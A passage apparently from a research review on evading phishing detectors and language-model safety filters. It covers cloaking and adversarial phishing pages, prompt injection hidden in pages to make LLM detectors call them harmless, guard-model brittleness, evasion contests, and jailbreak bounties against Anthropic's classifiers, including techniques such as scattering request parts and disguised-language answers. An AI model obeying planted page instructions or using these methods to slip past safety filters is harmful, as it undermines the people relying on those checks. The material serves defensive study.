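|---|---|---|---|
| Logo close to the brand's real one | 44.5% | 26.4% | 24.0% |
| Outdated logo | 15.4% | 19.4% | 10.2% |
| No logo | 4.4% | 8.8% | 4.8% |
| Different background behind the logo | 2.6% | 15.7% | 0.7% |
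| Other visible differences | 33.1% | 29.7% | 60.3% |

Ji and colleagues describe such differences as strategies for evading detection, but some probably had other causes. A phisher who reuses an old kit, for example, would probably show an outdated logo, which the detector misses because its list of logos doesn't go back far enough. When the researchers added more versions of each brand's logo to the list, Phishpedia's detection rate for listed brands rose from 74% to 88%.

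They also suspect deliberate manipulation where the logo looks right but scores too low. Of the 206 such failures they looked at for Phishpedia, 190 scored between 0.6 and the detector's threshold of 0.83. The scores could well fall in that range without any manipulation, because a good imitation usually gets a fairly high score, and any page that scored above 0.83 would have been caught and so left out of the sample. The phishers also had little reason to study these research detectors, since their victims relied on commercial ones.

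### Hiding the page from the classifier

A phisher who uses cloaking, which shows crawlers a harmless page, doesn't need to change the phishing page. The phisher's server can identify crawlers by details such as the visitor's network address, or the page can run tests in the visitor's browser.

Some phishers instead keep a link harmless while email filters scan it, then switch on the phishing page hours later. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help in any of these cases.

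Oest, Safei and colleagues (2018), in *Inside a Phisher's Mind*, examined 2,313 files of filtering rules from 1,794 phishing kits that were live in the first half of 2016. The rules blocked visits from security firms, search engines and researchers. Phishers want as many victims as possible, and a site that crawlers can't inspect is likely to stay off blocklists for longer. The kit's maker writes the rules once and includes them for every buyer, so even a phisher with few technical skills gets them.

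#### What reached employees' inboxes

Boulila and colleagues measured how common cloaking had become by studying emails that got past the commercial filters of five travel companies. Employees reported suspicious messages, and security experts confirmed 5,181 of them as malicious between January and October 2024. About half contained no link or other web content, so a web page classifier had nothing to examine. Most of these were attempts to start a conversation that would lead to fraud. Another 1,551 emails led to a working page with a fake login form.

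Of 1,267 messages that the researchers linked to password theft, 74% led to sites that used Cloudflare Turnstile, a free service that honest websites use to keep out automated visitors. About a quarter used a similar service from Google, usually as a second check. In 47 cases the visitor had to enter a one-time password that the phisher had sent separately. Other sites checked whether the visitor's email address was on the phisher's list of targets.

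A few phishers may also have tried to mislead classifiers directly. The pages behind 103 messages had a slight colour shift, which could disrupt a comparison with the real site. At least 270 emails had long stretches of random text after the message, perhaps to dilute its suspicious content. These tricks are as simple as those in the 2023 sample but harder to explain as accidents.

The 74% figure doesn't show how much the bot checks helped. If 74% of the phishing emails that the companies' filters blocked also led to sites with such checks, the checks made no difference to the filters. Boulila and colleagues had no such comparison, and they say they can't tell which technique got a message through, because the filters' workings are secret. Their count of cloaking may also be too low, because another 823 messages led to error pages, and some of those sites may have recognised the researchers'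 crawler.

The best response to cloaking is a crawler that looks like an ordinary visitor. Researchers built one and compared it with seven crawlers that anyone can download. Only three of the eight, including theirs, got past all three bot detection systems in the test. Another option is to inspect the page in the victim's own browser, as Chrome does.

#### Planning ahead

The phishers in the 2024 sample were willing to wait for their domains to age, though Allagan and colleagues counted domain age as a costly signal. The median domain was 24 days old when the emails arrived. The wait comes before the campaign, so a phisher who prepares many domains in advance loses little beyond the registration fee.

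Several security firms treat a domain as new until it is 90 days old. Only 102 of the 522 domains were older than that, so most reached employees even though they counted as new. At least 20 of the oldest belonged to small businesses whose sites phishers had broken into.

Only 82 of the 522 domains (16%) used a deceptive name, such as a misspelled brand. The kind of altered address that fooled many classifiers in the laboratory therefore appeared in a minority of these attacks. A phisher who uses an unrelated name is slightly less convincing to careful readers, but avoids crawlers that look only for imitations of famous names.

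### Whom the pages fool

Employees caught all the phishing emails in that sample, so it is weak evidence of how many people a typical evasive page would deceive. Draganovic and colleagues tested this with 126 volunteers, using screenshots of 18 real phishing pages that had got past the stricter threshold of Sigma's detector. They added two genuine pages and did not mention phishing to the volunteers, who rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed a popular brand's page.

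Ratings for the phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. People who worked with computers or took a strong interest in them were more sceptical overall, but on the first few pages they did no better than others. The most convincing pages came first, so the later drop in ratings could reflect worse imitations, growing suspicion or both.

These ratings don't show that most evasive pages fool most people. The researchers chose the 18 pages to cover a range of quality, and they describe most of the hundreds of pages that Sigma supplied as poorly made. Someone may also agree that a screenshot shows a Netflix page but be much less willing to type a password into that page.

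Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, added the comparison the earlier study lacked. They showed each of 470 people 15 screenshots, seven of them of genuine pages. For half of the participants, the other eight showed ordinary phishing pages. The rest saw four phishing pages the researchers had altered to evade their own classifier and four real phishing pages from the 100 evasive pages of July 2022. All the participants knew that the task was to spot phishing, so they probably did better than they would in daily life.

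Three of the four laboratory alterations fooled people about as often as ordinary phishing did. Participants tended to overlook even a new background image, which changes much of the page. They noticed the fourth alteration, added spelling mistakes, significantly more often. A large visual change can therefore be safer for a phisher than a small one that looks like an error.

People recognised the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. This fits the idea that crude changes that confuse a detector also warn the user. However, the researchers did not have the same real pages with and without the changes, so the evasive pages may have been easier to recognise because less skilled phishers made them.

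Participants in the 2023 study who knew a brand found imitations of it slightly more convincing, and participants in the 2024 study who said they often visited a brand's site were worse at spotting fakes of it. Yuan and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the reason.

### When a disguise is worth it

Suppose that a page has a chance p of passing the detector and would fool a share h of the people who see it. Its overall success rate is p × h. A disguise that changes these values to p′ and h′ is worthwhile, leaving aside the effort of making it, only if

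p′ × h′ > p × h

Suppose the ordinary page fools 40% of the people who see it, while the disguised one looks slightly wrong and fools only 20%. Which page fools more people overall depends on how good the detector is.

| Detector | Ordinary page passes | Disguised page passes | Success of ordinary page | Success of disguised page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 90% | 4% | 18% |
| Weak | 90% | 100% | 36% | 20% |

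The disguise more than quadruples the phisher's success against the strong detector, even though it halves the number of visitors who believe the page, but reduces it against the weak one. Chrome's scoring model missed about 90% of ordinary phishing pages in 2020, so phishers had little reason to disguise their pages from it. Phishers in the field studies may have used simple tactics partly because detectors were weak, and they might put more effort into disguises if detectors improved.

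The need to convince a person mainly limits attacks on visual detectors. Invisible changes to a page's code do not change h, so the visitor's suspicion does not help a detector that reads only code.

### How much harm comes before the warning

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how long phishing campaigns last and how quickly warnings appear, with help from a large financial company that phishers often imitate. Many phishing pages load images or other files from the real company's website, which records each request. From these records, the researchers counted 4.8 million visits by potential victims between October 2018 and September 2019.

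On average, 21 hours passed between the first and last victim's visit to a phishing site. Security organisations detected the site nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their peak. About 38% of the visits came after detection, so even immediate warnings in every browser, obeyed by every visitor, would not have prevented the other 62%. At least 7% of visitors later suffered fraud.

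The method misses phishing pages that load nothing from the real site, and it covers only one company's customers. The researchers estimate that they saw 39% of the known phishing hosts that imitated the company.

*PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020) measured how long phishing sites take to appear on browser blocklists after someone reports them. Over nine months, the researchers set up 2,862 harmless imitations of PayPal phishing sites and reported them to the organisations that run the blocklists. Simple sites took as little as 55 minutes on average to appear. Common evasion techniques raised the average to as much as 2 hours and 58 minutes and made blocklisting up to 19% less likely. Some sites with more advanced cloaking never appeared.

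These times are much shorter than the nine hours that real phishing sites had before detection, although the two studies measured different things. Much of the delay in practice probably comes from finding the site, and cloaking can add to it. Oest and colleagues found that a newer reporting method, which lets people attach evidence such as a screenshot, could speed up the blocklisting of evasive sites.

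In *Sunrise to Sunset*, the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, so the average of 21 hours is a poor guide to where most of the harm occurs. These attacks averaged about 74 times as many victims each as the others. Some stayed online for up to nine months and deceived tens of thousands of people from a single hacked domain. An analyst who takes a day to review a page would be too late for most campaigns, but could still prevent a great deal of harm from one that lasts for months.

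## Laboratory tests of filters built on language models

A language model can read a suspicious page in seconds, while an analyst may take hours to get to it. Several research groups have therefore built phishing detectors from the kind of model that runs a chatbot. Evading one of these detectors is much like getting past an AI service's content filter, since both require misleading a language model that classifies text. Tests of these detectors, and of the language models that developers use as content filters, show how much of the earlier evidence on evading phishing classifiers applies to filters built on language models.

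### How a language model reads a page

Older detectors use only a fixed list of features, whereas a language model takes the page's text or code directly as input. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model converts each token to numbers that depend on the tokens around it. The word "login" beside a bank's name and a form that sends data to an unrelated site therefore produces different numbers from "login" in a news article. The model still classifies in a feature space, but the features come from training and nobody can write them down as a list, so a phisher can't look up which ones to change. A phisher who can query the model can still see whether a change worked.

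Some detectors use a small model trained on labelled pages to output a score. Others send the page to a large general-purpose model with written instructions, for example to decide whether the page is phishing. The large model receives the instructions and the page together as text and, unlike a logistic regression classifier, may follow an instruction on the page as if the operator had written it.

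### A small model in the browser

*PhishLang* (Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, NDSS security conference, February 2026) describes a small, trained detector. Its model, MobileBERT, has 25 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and typically classifies a page in under a second, even on a cheap laptop. A model nearly 300 times as large was one percentage point more accurate but took 34 seconds.

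MobileBERT can process only 512 tokens at a time, far fewer than the code of a typical page contains, so a parser extracts the parts that address the visitor or do something, such as headings, links, forms and scripts. Two researchers chose these parts after examining 500 phishing pages. People still decide what the detector analyzes, but they choose parts of a page instead of individual features.

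In a test with equal numbers of phishing and harmless pages, PhishLang was 94% accurate and wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. Its false alarm rate appears to have been far lower in live use. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it scanned 42.7 million domains that had just obtained a security certificate, and flagged 25,796 sites. The researchers checked 2,500 of these by hand and confirmed 95.5% as phishing, which suggests about 1,200 false alarms in total, or roughly 0.003% of the domains. A 7% rate would have produced about three million false alarms. Either the harmless pages in the live stream were much easier to classify or the detector ran with a stricter threshold.

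#### Changes that the visitor can't see

The team then attacked PhishLang with 15 kinds of change to a page's code, none of which alters the page's appearance. A search program combined the changes, guided by the detector's confidence score and limited to 35 queries per page. PhishLang missed 899 of 6,725 phishing pages, or 13%. It would have missed about 4% without the attack, so the changes lowered its detection rate by roughly nine percentage points. In the earlier laboratory experiments, one invisible change got every page past a random forest that read page code. The pages and changes differed, so the comparison isn't direct, but PhishLang seems to have been much harder to fool this way.

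In response, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh made the parser skip content that a browser wouldn't display, and they retrained the model on altered pages. Misses fell from 899 to 91, or 1.4%.

The retrained detector missed fewer altered pages than the original detector missed when nobody attacked it, which is somewhat suspicious. The researchers altered the pages in their test set and then retrained the detector on altered pages, but their description doesn't make clear whether they kept the two sets separate. The second test also used the same 15 kinds of change, whereas a phisher who knew about the fixes would look for a different kind.

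Skipping hidden content will probably remain effective for longer than retraining. The detector then reads something closer to what the visitor sees, so a phisher has to make more of the disguise visible and risk putting the victim off. Retraining teaches the model to recognise particular disguises, and earlier experiments with altered web addresses showed that this can carry over poorly to new ones.

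PhishLang's developers also built 500 imitation phishing sites and visited them with several products as soon as the sites went live. PhishLang caught 91%, Chrome with Enhanced Protection 44%, and Chrome's browser model alone 15%. The test favored PhishLang because the developers designed the sites around the same categories of trick they had used to improve it. The test also included no harmless pages, so it did not measure false alarms, and commercial products give up some detection to avoid those.

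### Recognising a brand without a list

Detectors that compare logos need a list of brands, but a large language model can already recognize thousands of brands from its training. In one design, the model first identifies the brand that a page appears to belong to, then assesses whether the web address belongs to that brand.

In *From ML to LLM*, Kulkarni, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tested this design alongside three older detectors. Their program, PhishOracle, starts from a genuine page and adds randomly chosen signs of phishing, including small changes to the logo. It takes about 1.5 seconds per page and does not query a detector.

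| Detector | Ordinary phishing caught | PhishOracle pages caught |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, features of address and code | 98% | 71% |
| VisualPhishNet, compares screenshots | 88% | 73% |
| Phishpedia, compares logos | 82% | 40% |
| Language model, reads page code | 74% | 68% |
| Language model, reads screenshots | 97% | 80% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the language model is more robust. With screenshots, it caught the largest share of the PhishOracle pages. With page code, its detection rate fell by only six points, but the rate started so low that the model still caught fewer altered pages than the decision trees did. It had also wrongly flagged about 24% of the harmless pages in the ordinary test, too many for practical use.

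The table overstates the effect of the disguises, because the ordinary phishing pages came from real criminals, while the PhishOracle pages were made from genuine sites. The two groups therefore differ in many ways besides the disguises. Phishpedia may have done badly partly because the researchers retrained it on a smaller dataset than its developers had used.

In one failure, the model correctly recognised an imitation of Yahoo's page but accepted a lookalike address as one that Yahoo owned. The altered logo did not cause this error. A list of Yahoo's real domains would have prevented it, but the operator would then have to maintain a list again. The study used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024 that newer ones surpassed long ago, so its detection rates are mainly of historical interest.

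### Instructions aimed at the detector

A phisher can put text in a page where visitors won't notice it but the model will read it, and use it to claim that the page is harmless or to disrupt the model's answer. Researchers call this prompt injection. The phisher doesn't need to know the detector's features or search for changes that evade it, and can reuse the same text on every page. The added text also leaves the page just as convincing to the victim.

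*KnowPhish* (2024) describes a phishing detector that combines a language model with a large store of brand information. Its trials on 200 phishing pages included an early test of one such instruction. The paper reports "certain robustness", in some cases only after the researchers added defences.

In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) ran a much larger test on four models released in 2025. They imitated the login pages of ten famous brands and made 2,000 pages by inserting each of 25 messages in each of eight places. Without the messages, every model recognised all ten imitations in each of five trials.

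The researchers tested the models with a short request for a verdict, detailed instructions from earlier research, or a defence they had designed. The defence marks everything from the page as untrusted, supplies a list of the brand's real domains and checks that the answer has the right format. They also inserted messages into 25 real phishing pages to make 225 altered versions, and tested 250 ordinary websites for false alarms.

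| | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, short request | 39.9% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 64.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded, detailed instructions | 10.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
| Attacks that succeeded, with the defence | 0.3% | 26.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |
| Same, on real phishing pages | 8.9% | 25.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Harmless sites flagged, with the defence | 1.2% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 25.2% |

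More detailed instructions helped GPT-5 a great deal but made Grok 4 Fast worse. The defence helped all four models, although it also led Gemma to flag a quarter of the harmless sites. GPT-5's 8.9% on real pages is probably a better guide to practice than its impressive 0.3% in the other test. The two tests used different mixtures of messages, so the use of real pages may not explain the whole difference.

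Koide and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the model's output is anything other than "phishing". This includes refusals and garbled output, which would stop an automated system from working. Whether they would also let the phishing page through depends on how the operator handles them. A detector that sent every page without a clear verdict to an analyst would turn many of these successes into failures, but the analyst would have more pages to review.

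In another respect the figures may be too low. The researchers tested every version of the detector with the same 25 messages, rather than writing new ones to get past the defence. They also chose famous brands and random web addresses, which made the pages easy to recognise as fakes.

An honest website has little reason to tell a phishing detector what to conclude, so a hidden instruction could count as evidence of fraud. The defence is to instruct the model to treat such text as evidence instead of obeying it. That is sensible, but it relies on the same model that the text is meant to mislead.

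Some systems give a language model only a narrower task, such as naming a page's brand or deciding whether it asks for a password, but attacks can still fool the model. In a small test with 40 pages, the attacks succeeded between 2.5% and 25% of the time, depending on the model and the task.

Even without attacks, GPT-5 wasn't accurate or fast enough to check every page before a browser opens it. With the defence, it took nearly 15 seconds per site and flagged three of the 250 harmless sites. At that rate, if 1% of pages were phishing, more than half of its warnings would be false. It would work better as a later check, used only on pages that a faster filter has flagged as suspicious, which is how Chrome uses Gemini.

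### Guard models and unfamiliar prompts

A content filter that uses a language model to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe is often called a guard model. Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba and others publish theirs for anyone to download.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) used 1,445 English prompts to test ten filters built on language models. Most of the prompts came from public collections, and 145 were newly written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%. It labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

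| Guard model | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts | Correct on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |

Young recommends judging guard models by how little their accuracy falls on new prompts, but this is a poor criterion by itself. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts were meant to pass, so a filter that blocked everything would score 93% on them. The criterion would favour the last two models in the table, but both did badly on harmless prompts, and their better scores on new prompts may come from flagging more of everything.

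The mixture of prompts distorts the comparison for permissive models too. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, and a filter that passes almost everything is scored as correct on those. Calculated from the published totals, LlamaGuard-3-8B's detection rate was 21% or 22% on the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% on the harmful new ones. Its apparent fall of 26 points therefore nearly disappears when only harmful prompts are counted. Qwen3Guard's detection rate still fell sharply, from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

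#### Whether contamination explains the fall

One possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the test prompts, or close copies, were in the model's training data. The model may then flag those prompts without having learned what makes them harmful. This is plausible because the public prompts had been online for some time, and developers of guard models look for this kind of material. Young suggests contamination as a possible cause but acknowledges that the study can't prove it.

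The new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. Many public prompts openly request something harmful or use a well-known jailbreak, while the new ones tend to sound professional and cover subjects that honest people also need to know about. One example is a question about which household chemicals nobody should mix. The study appears to have counted a guard model as wrong if it called prompts in that category safe, though many people would agree with the model.

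Other new prompts are attempts to talk a shop's chatbot into giving a refund. A shop might well want to block them, but a general guard model is built to catch the dangers on its developer's list, such as violence and weapons. It can pass a dishonest refund request and still work as designed. The study reports that its annotators agreed closely on the labels, which shows that they shared a standard, but not that the guard models' developers were trying to meet it.

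Researchers could test for contamination better by writing new requests as blunt as the old ones, on the same subjects, and giving both sets to the same model. If accuracy were much lower on the new requests, memorisation of the old ones would be the likely reason. If accuracy were similar, the drop in Young's study would mostly reflect harder or disputed prompts. Whatever caused that drop, the study shows that a high score on public collections is a poor guide to performance on other kinds of prompts.

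The study's figure of 33.8% has a margin of error of about eight points because it is based on only 145 new prompts, which the author wrote expecting them to be difficult. The author left out commercial filters because their terms of service restrict this kind of testing. The results cover guard models available by November 2025 and may not apply to later ones.

#### A filter that answers the prompt

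Two of the guard models sometimes replied to a prompt instead of labelling it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses, and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. In one case, the filter responded to a request for an example of a fake news article by writing one.

This failure resembles that of the phishing detectors that followed instructions written on a page. Both systems are built on general-purpose models, and both can act on text they should only judge. Young warns that the failure turns a safety tool into a source of harmful content, but that would happen only if the operator showed users the filter's output, which a service normally has no reason to do. The more likely harm is that the filter returns no verdict. As with phishing pages, the effect then depends on whether the service blocks or passes an exchange without one.

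### Verdicts that change without an attacker

A filter is brittle if changes that shouldn't matter alter its verdict, even when nobody intended them. Evasion requires someone who wants a harmful input to pass. PhishLang was brittle to changes of language. It missed 261 real phishing pages that other security tools flagged, and 118 of those were in Japanese, Spanish, German or Italian. The phishers had simply written in their victims' language, and the training data was mostly English. After the researchers added automatic translation, PhishLang caught 115 of the 118.

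A guard model's accuracy can depend on how its operator words the request for a label. Young tried seven wordings on five models. Accuracy varied by one percentage point for Qwen3Guard but ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% for Google's ShieldGemma-2B.

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, studied a change that happens in many ordinary products. A chatbot often looks up documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests and added five passages from Wikipedia to each. The passages didn't make the requests any less harmful, so a reliable filter should have given the same verdict with and without them. They measured how often it didn't:

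flip rate = number of inputs whose verdict changed / total number of inputs

Researchers tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two general-purpose OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which they instructed to act as filters. With passages that no attacker had chosen, an average of 10.9% of verdicts on requests changed, ranging from 3% to 24%, as did an average of 8.4% of verdicts on answers.

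Most of the flips replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. This was true of 72% of the flips on requests and 64% of the 150 flips on answers that the researchers checked by hand. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on harmful requests and had the most one-sided errors, with about 90% of its flips going from correct to wrong.

The pattern reversed for 1,569 harmless requests that filters often block by mistake. About 14% of the verdicts on these requests changed, but two thirds of the changes corrected an error. The passages seem to have pushed the filters towards "safe" in both cases, much as a more lenient threshold would. She and her colleagues suggest that the models associate encyclopedic text with harmless content. An operator who measured a filter's error rates without documents would therefore misjudge how it behaves in a product that adds them.

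One passage had nearly as much effect as ten, and randomly chosen passages changed verdicts too. Two simple remedies helped little. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason longer reduced its flip rate by about half a percentage point for requests and 1.5 points for answers. Telling the filters to ignore the documents usually reduced the number of flips, but for four of the five models, a larger share of the remaining flips on requests were for the worse.

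An operator can avoid much of the problem for requests by filtering what the user typed before adding any documents. The documents would then need their own check, since an attacker may have written one of them. Answers are harder to separate from the material they refer to.

Brittleness makes deliberate evasion cheaper. Suppose that an irrelevant addition gets 8% of blocked requests through, and that each addition works or fails independently of the others. Someone who tries ten additions would then succeed with probability

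1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

The attempts wouldn't be independent, because some requests are so plainly harmful that no Wikipedia passage would change the filter's verdict. The calculation still shows why a modest flip rate matters more when someone is searching for passages that change the verdict.

### High scores that don't carry over

Detectors of both kinds have done well on familiar tests and much worse on new ones. The table shows the share of harmful inputs that each classifier missed.

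| Classifier | Missed in the familiar test | Missed in the new test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined classifiers for web addresses | 0% | 92% | Sabir and colleagues |
| Decision trees for web pages | 2% | 29% | Kulkarni and colleagues |
| Phishpedia | 18% | 60% | Kulkarni and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 9% to 10% | 64% to 71% | Young, recalculated for harmful prompts |

The results in these rows have a common cause, at least in part. A classifier learns whatever separates the harmful examples in its training data from the harmless ones, and this helps it score well on a test drawn from similar data. The address classifiers learned the names of popular brands, and a guard model may learn the style of published jailbreaks. Replacing hand-picked features with language models hasn't removed this problem, although the results for the language model that read screenshots in PhishOracle's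 test show that it can be less severe.

The last row is harder to interpret than the others because a prompt, unlike a phishing page, has no fixed status as harmful or harmless. An imitation of Yahoo's login page that collects passwords is phishing, whatever it looks like, and its victims will eventually confirm it. A question about how ransomware works may come from a student or a criminal, and the harm depends on what the model answers and what the person then does. Researchers who write a benchmark for prompts have to decide these cases themselves, so part of a guard model's error rate is disagreement with their judgments.

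## Contests and paid red-teaming

A researcher who tests a filter usually decides in advance which attacks to try. In an open contest, anyone can try any attack the rules allow, and a prize gives people a reason to keep going after the obvious ideas fail. Two such contests, in 2021 and 2022, targeted phishing detectors. AI companies pay for similar work, called red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission so the owner can measure and fix its weaknesses.

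### The phishing contests

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition added a phishing track in 2021. *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), by CUJO AI, the security company that supplied the detectors, explains the rules. Entrants had six weeks to alter ten artificial phishing pages so that seven detectors, which read only a page's code, would accept them as legitimate. Each altered page had to look exactly the same as the original in a browser. A page earned one point for each detector that scored it below 0.1, so the maximum total was 70 points. In a tie, the entrant who had sent fewer queries won.

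| Place | Points | Queries sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 |
| 5 | 48 | 301 |
| 6 | 40 | 1,113 |
| 7 | 36 | 129 |
| 8 | 4 | 98 |
| 9 | 3 | 110,222 |

Good ideas clearly helped more than large numbers of attempts. A full solution took at least 70 queries, one for each pair of page and detector, and the winners used fewer than five per pair. CUJO AI's own testers had needed about 5,000 queries and a few days of intense work, although they knew something about the detectors. One entrant near the bottom of the table made over 110,000 queries and scored three points.

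The winners were data scientists from the security company Kaspersky. Their routine work involves this kind of protection, according to Securelist, the company's research site. When they started, the leader already had full marks with 343 queries, so they could win only by using fewer. A criminal wouldn't have to win a tie-break and would probably send more queries and do less thinking.

Each of the four perfect scores reflects roughly one successful idea applied 70 times, because the seven detectors were versions of one model, each ignoring extreme values in more features than the last. CUJO AI had also expected that a trick would usually work on every page or on none.

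For the 2022 contest, the organisers tried to block the previous year's approach, in which many entrants had disguised a page's code in a way the browser would undo. Some of the new detectors therefore learned from the page as a browser builds it. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports that the old tricks stopped working. The organisers also removed all query limits and received 78,214 queries for the phishing track, but the winner wasn't the entrant who sent the most.

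*Evading Anti-Phishing Models* (Gao, Ampel and Samtani, 2024) describes the attempts of the team that came third. The team first reused the 2021 approach, which now earned 20 of a possible 80 points against eight detectors. They then combined phishing pages with harmless content in a different way, which brought 67 of the 80 scores below 0.1 and left none above 0.13. However, some of the altered pages no longer looked identical to the originals, and the team finished with 46 points.

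The repair looks less effective at a realistic threshold. Google's early classifier blocked a page only if its score was above 0.5, whereas contestants had to get their pages' scores below 0.1. Judging by the scores Gao and colleagues published, a threshold of 0.5 would have let through 41 of the 80 combinations with the old approach and all 80 with the new one, ignoring the check on appearance. The organisers had closed off one trick, and a small team working by hand found a replacement before the contest ended.

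The contests also made evasion easier by showing entrants the exact score after every attempt and imposing no penalty for failure. None of the detectors used the page's address or an image of the page, which many commercial detectors use. The results show how quickly a skilled person who can practise freely can defeat a detector that analyses only the page's code.

### Training a filter from written rules

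Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are harder for attackers to practise on, because the company runs them on its own servers and shows users no scores. They also classify text by its meaning instead of by a fixed set of features. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who developed the original version, describe how the company trains a filter on examples that Claude writes from a list of principles.

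The list has one set of categories for content the filter should block, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and another for similar content it should allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A version of Claude trained to help without refusing writes the examples, and another model removes any refusals that remain. The team also gives a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and prompts it to invent new ones. Contractors write harmless questions so that the examples include plenty of ordinary use.

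The list of allowed content matters as much as the list of forbidden content. A filter trained only on weapons questions labelled "harmful", with no harmless chemistry questions for comparison, might block chemistry in general. The method also lets staff respond quickly to a new danger, because they can add a category and generate examples without waiting for real cases.

The original system had separate filters for prompts and answers. After every token, the answer filter estimated the chance that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate crossed the threshold, the service stopped the answer. It couldn't take back what the user had already read, so an estimate that rose too late was almost as bad as having no estimate.

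### The first bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people, 183 of whom it counts as active, to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Participants had two months to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make a guarded Claude model answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000.

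Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is cautious. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The best participant got six answers with about the same detail as an unguarded model.

One report seemed to succeed at first, but only because a fault in the surrounding software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. The researchers don't count this as a failure of the classifier, which is reasonable if the aim is to study classifiers. But somebody who wanted the answer wouldn't care which part had failed. The timeouts in Chrome's filter were a weakness of the same kind.

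A bigger reservation about the result is that the prototype refused too many harmless questions for Anthropic to use it in a product. Any filter can withstand a bounty if its threshold is strict enough. Anthropic later built a more practical version, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The small rise in refusals and the 95% block rate that Anthropic reported in 2025 come from this later version, not the prototype tested in the bounty.

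In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded Claude model for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one participant's jailbreak universal and another's borderline. The borderline one had to be changed for some questions, and for the last question it needed parts of the answer supplied in advance. The other two participants' jailbreaks did not meet the contest's criteria for being universal.

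Anthropic points out two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real weapon-maker could find out only by following the instructions. The company also left the filter unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering the filter and retrained it on what their users had found. The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, though most participants ran it again.

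The prizes may also have affected who took part. Anthropic announced them on the third day and eventually paid $55,000 to the four participants who finished. Averaged over the time all participants spent, this is about $15 an hour, which is low pay for an expert. Some of the people most able to break the filter may have chosen better-paid work.

### Judging the whole exchange

Anthropic kept testing the older design and found two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter the parts of a harmful request among harmless material and have the model put them together, which got past the filter on prompts. They could also have the model answer in disguised language, which a filter that checked only the answer could not decode.

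The obvious remedy is to show the filter both sides of the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues did this with an "exchange classifier", then spent most of their effort on reducing the computation it needs. They paid red-teamers up to $35,000 to attack four successive designs. They call a jailbreak a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

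| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Added computing (older design = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, cheap filter first | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, internal probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

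The last row shows the system that Anthropic considers ready for general use. Its testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run a model, compared with 23.7% for the original.

#### Why the probe is cheap

The saving comes from having two stages and from what the first stage reads. A separate classifier has to process every word of the conversation from scratch, whereas the probe reuses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each, the probe's weighted sum takes

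2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

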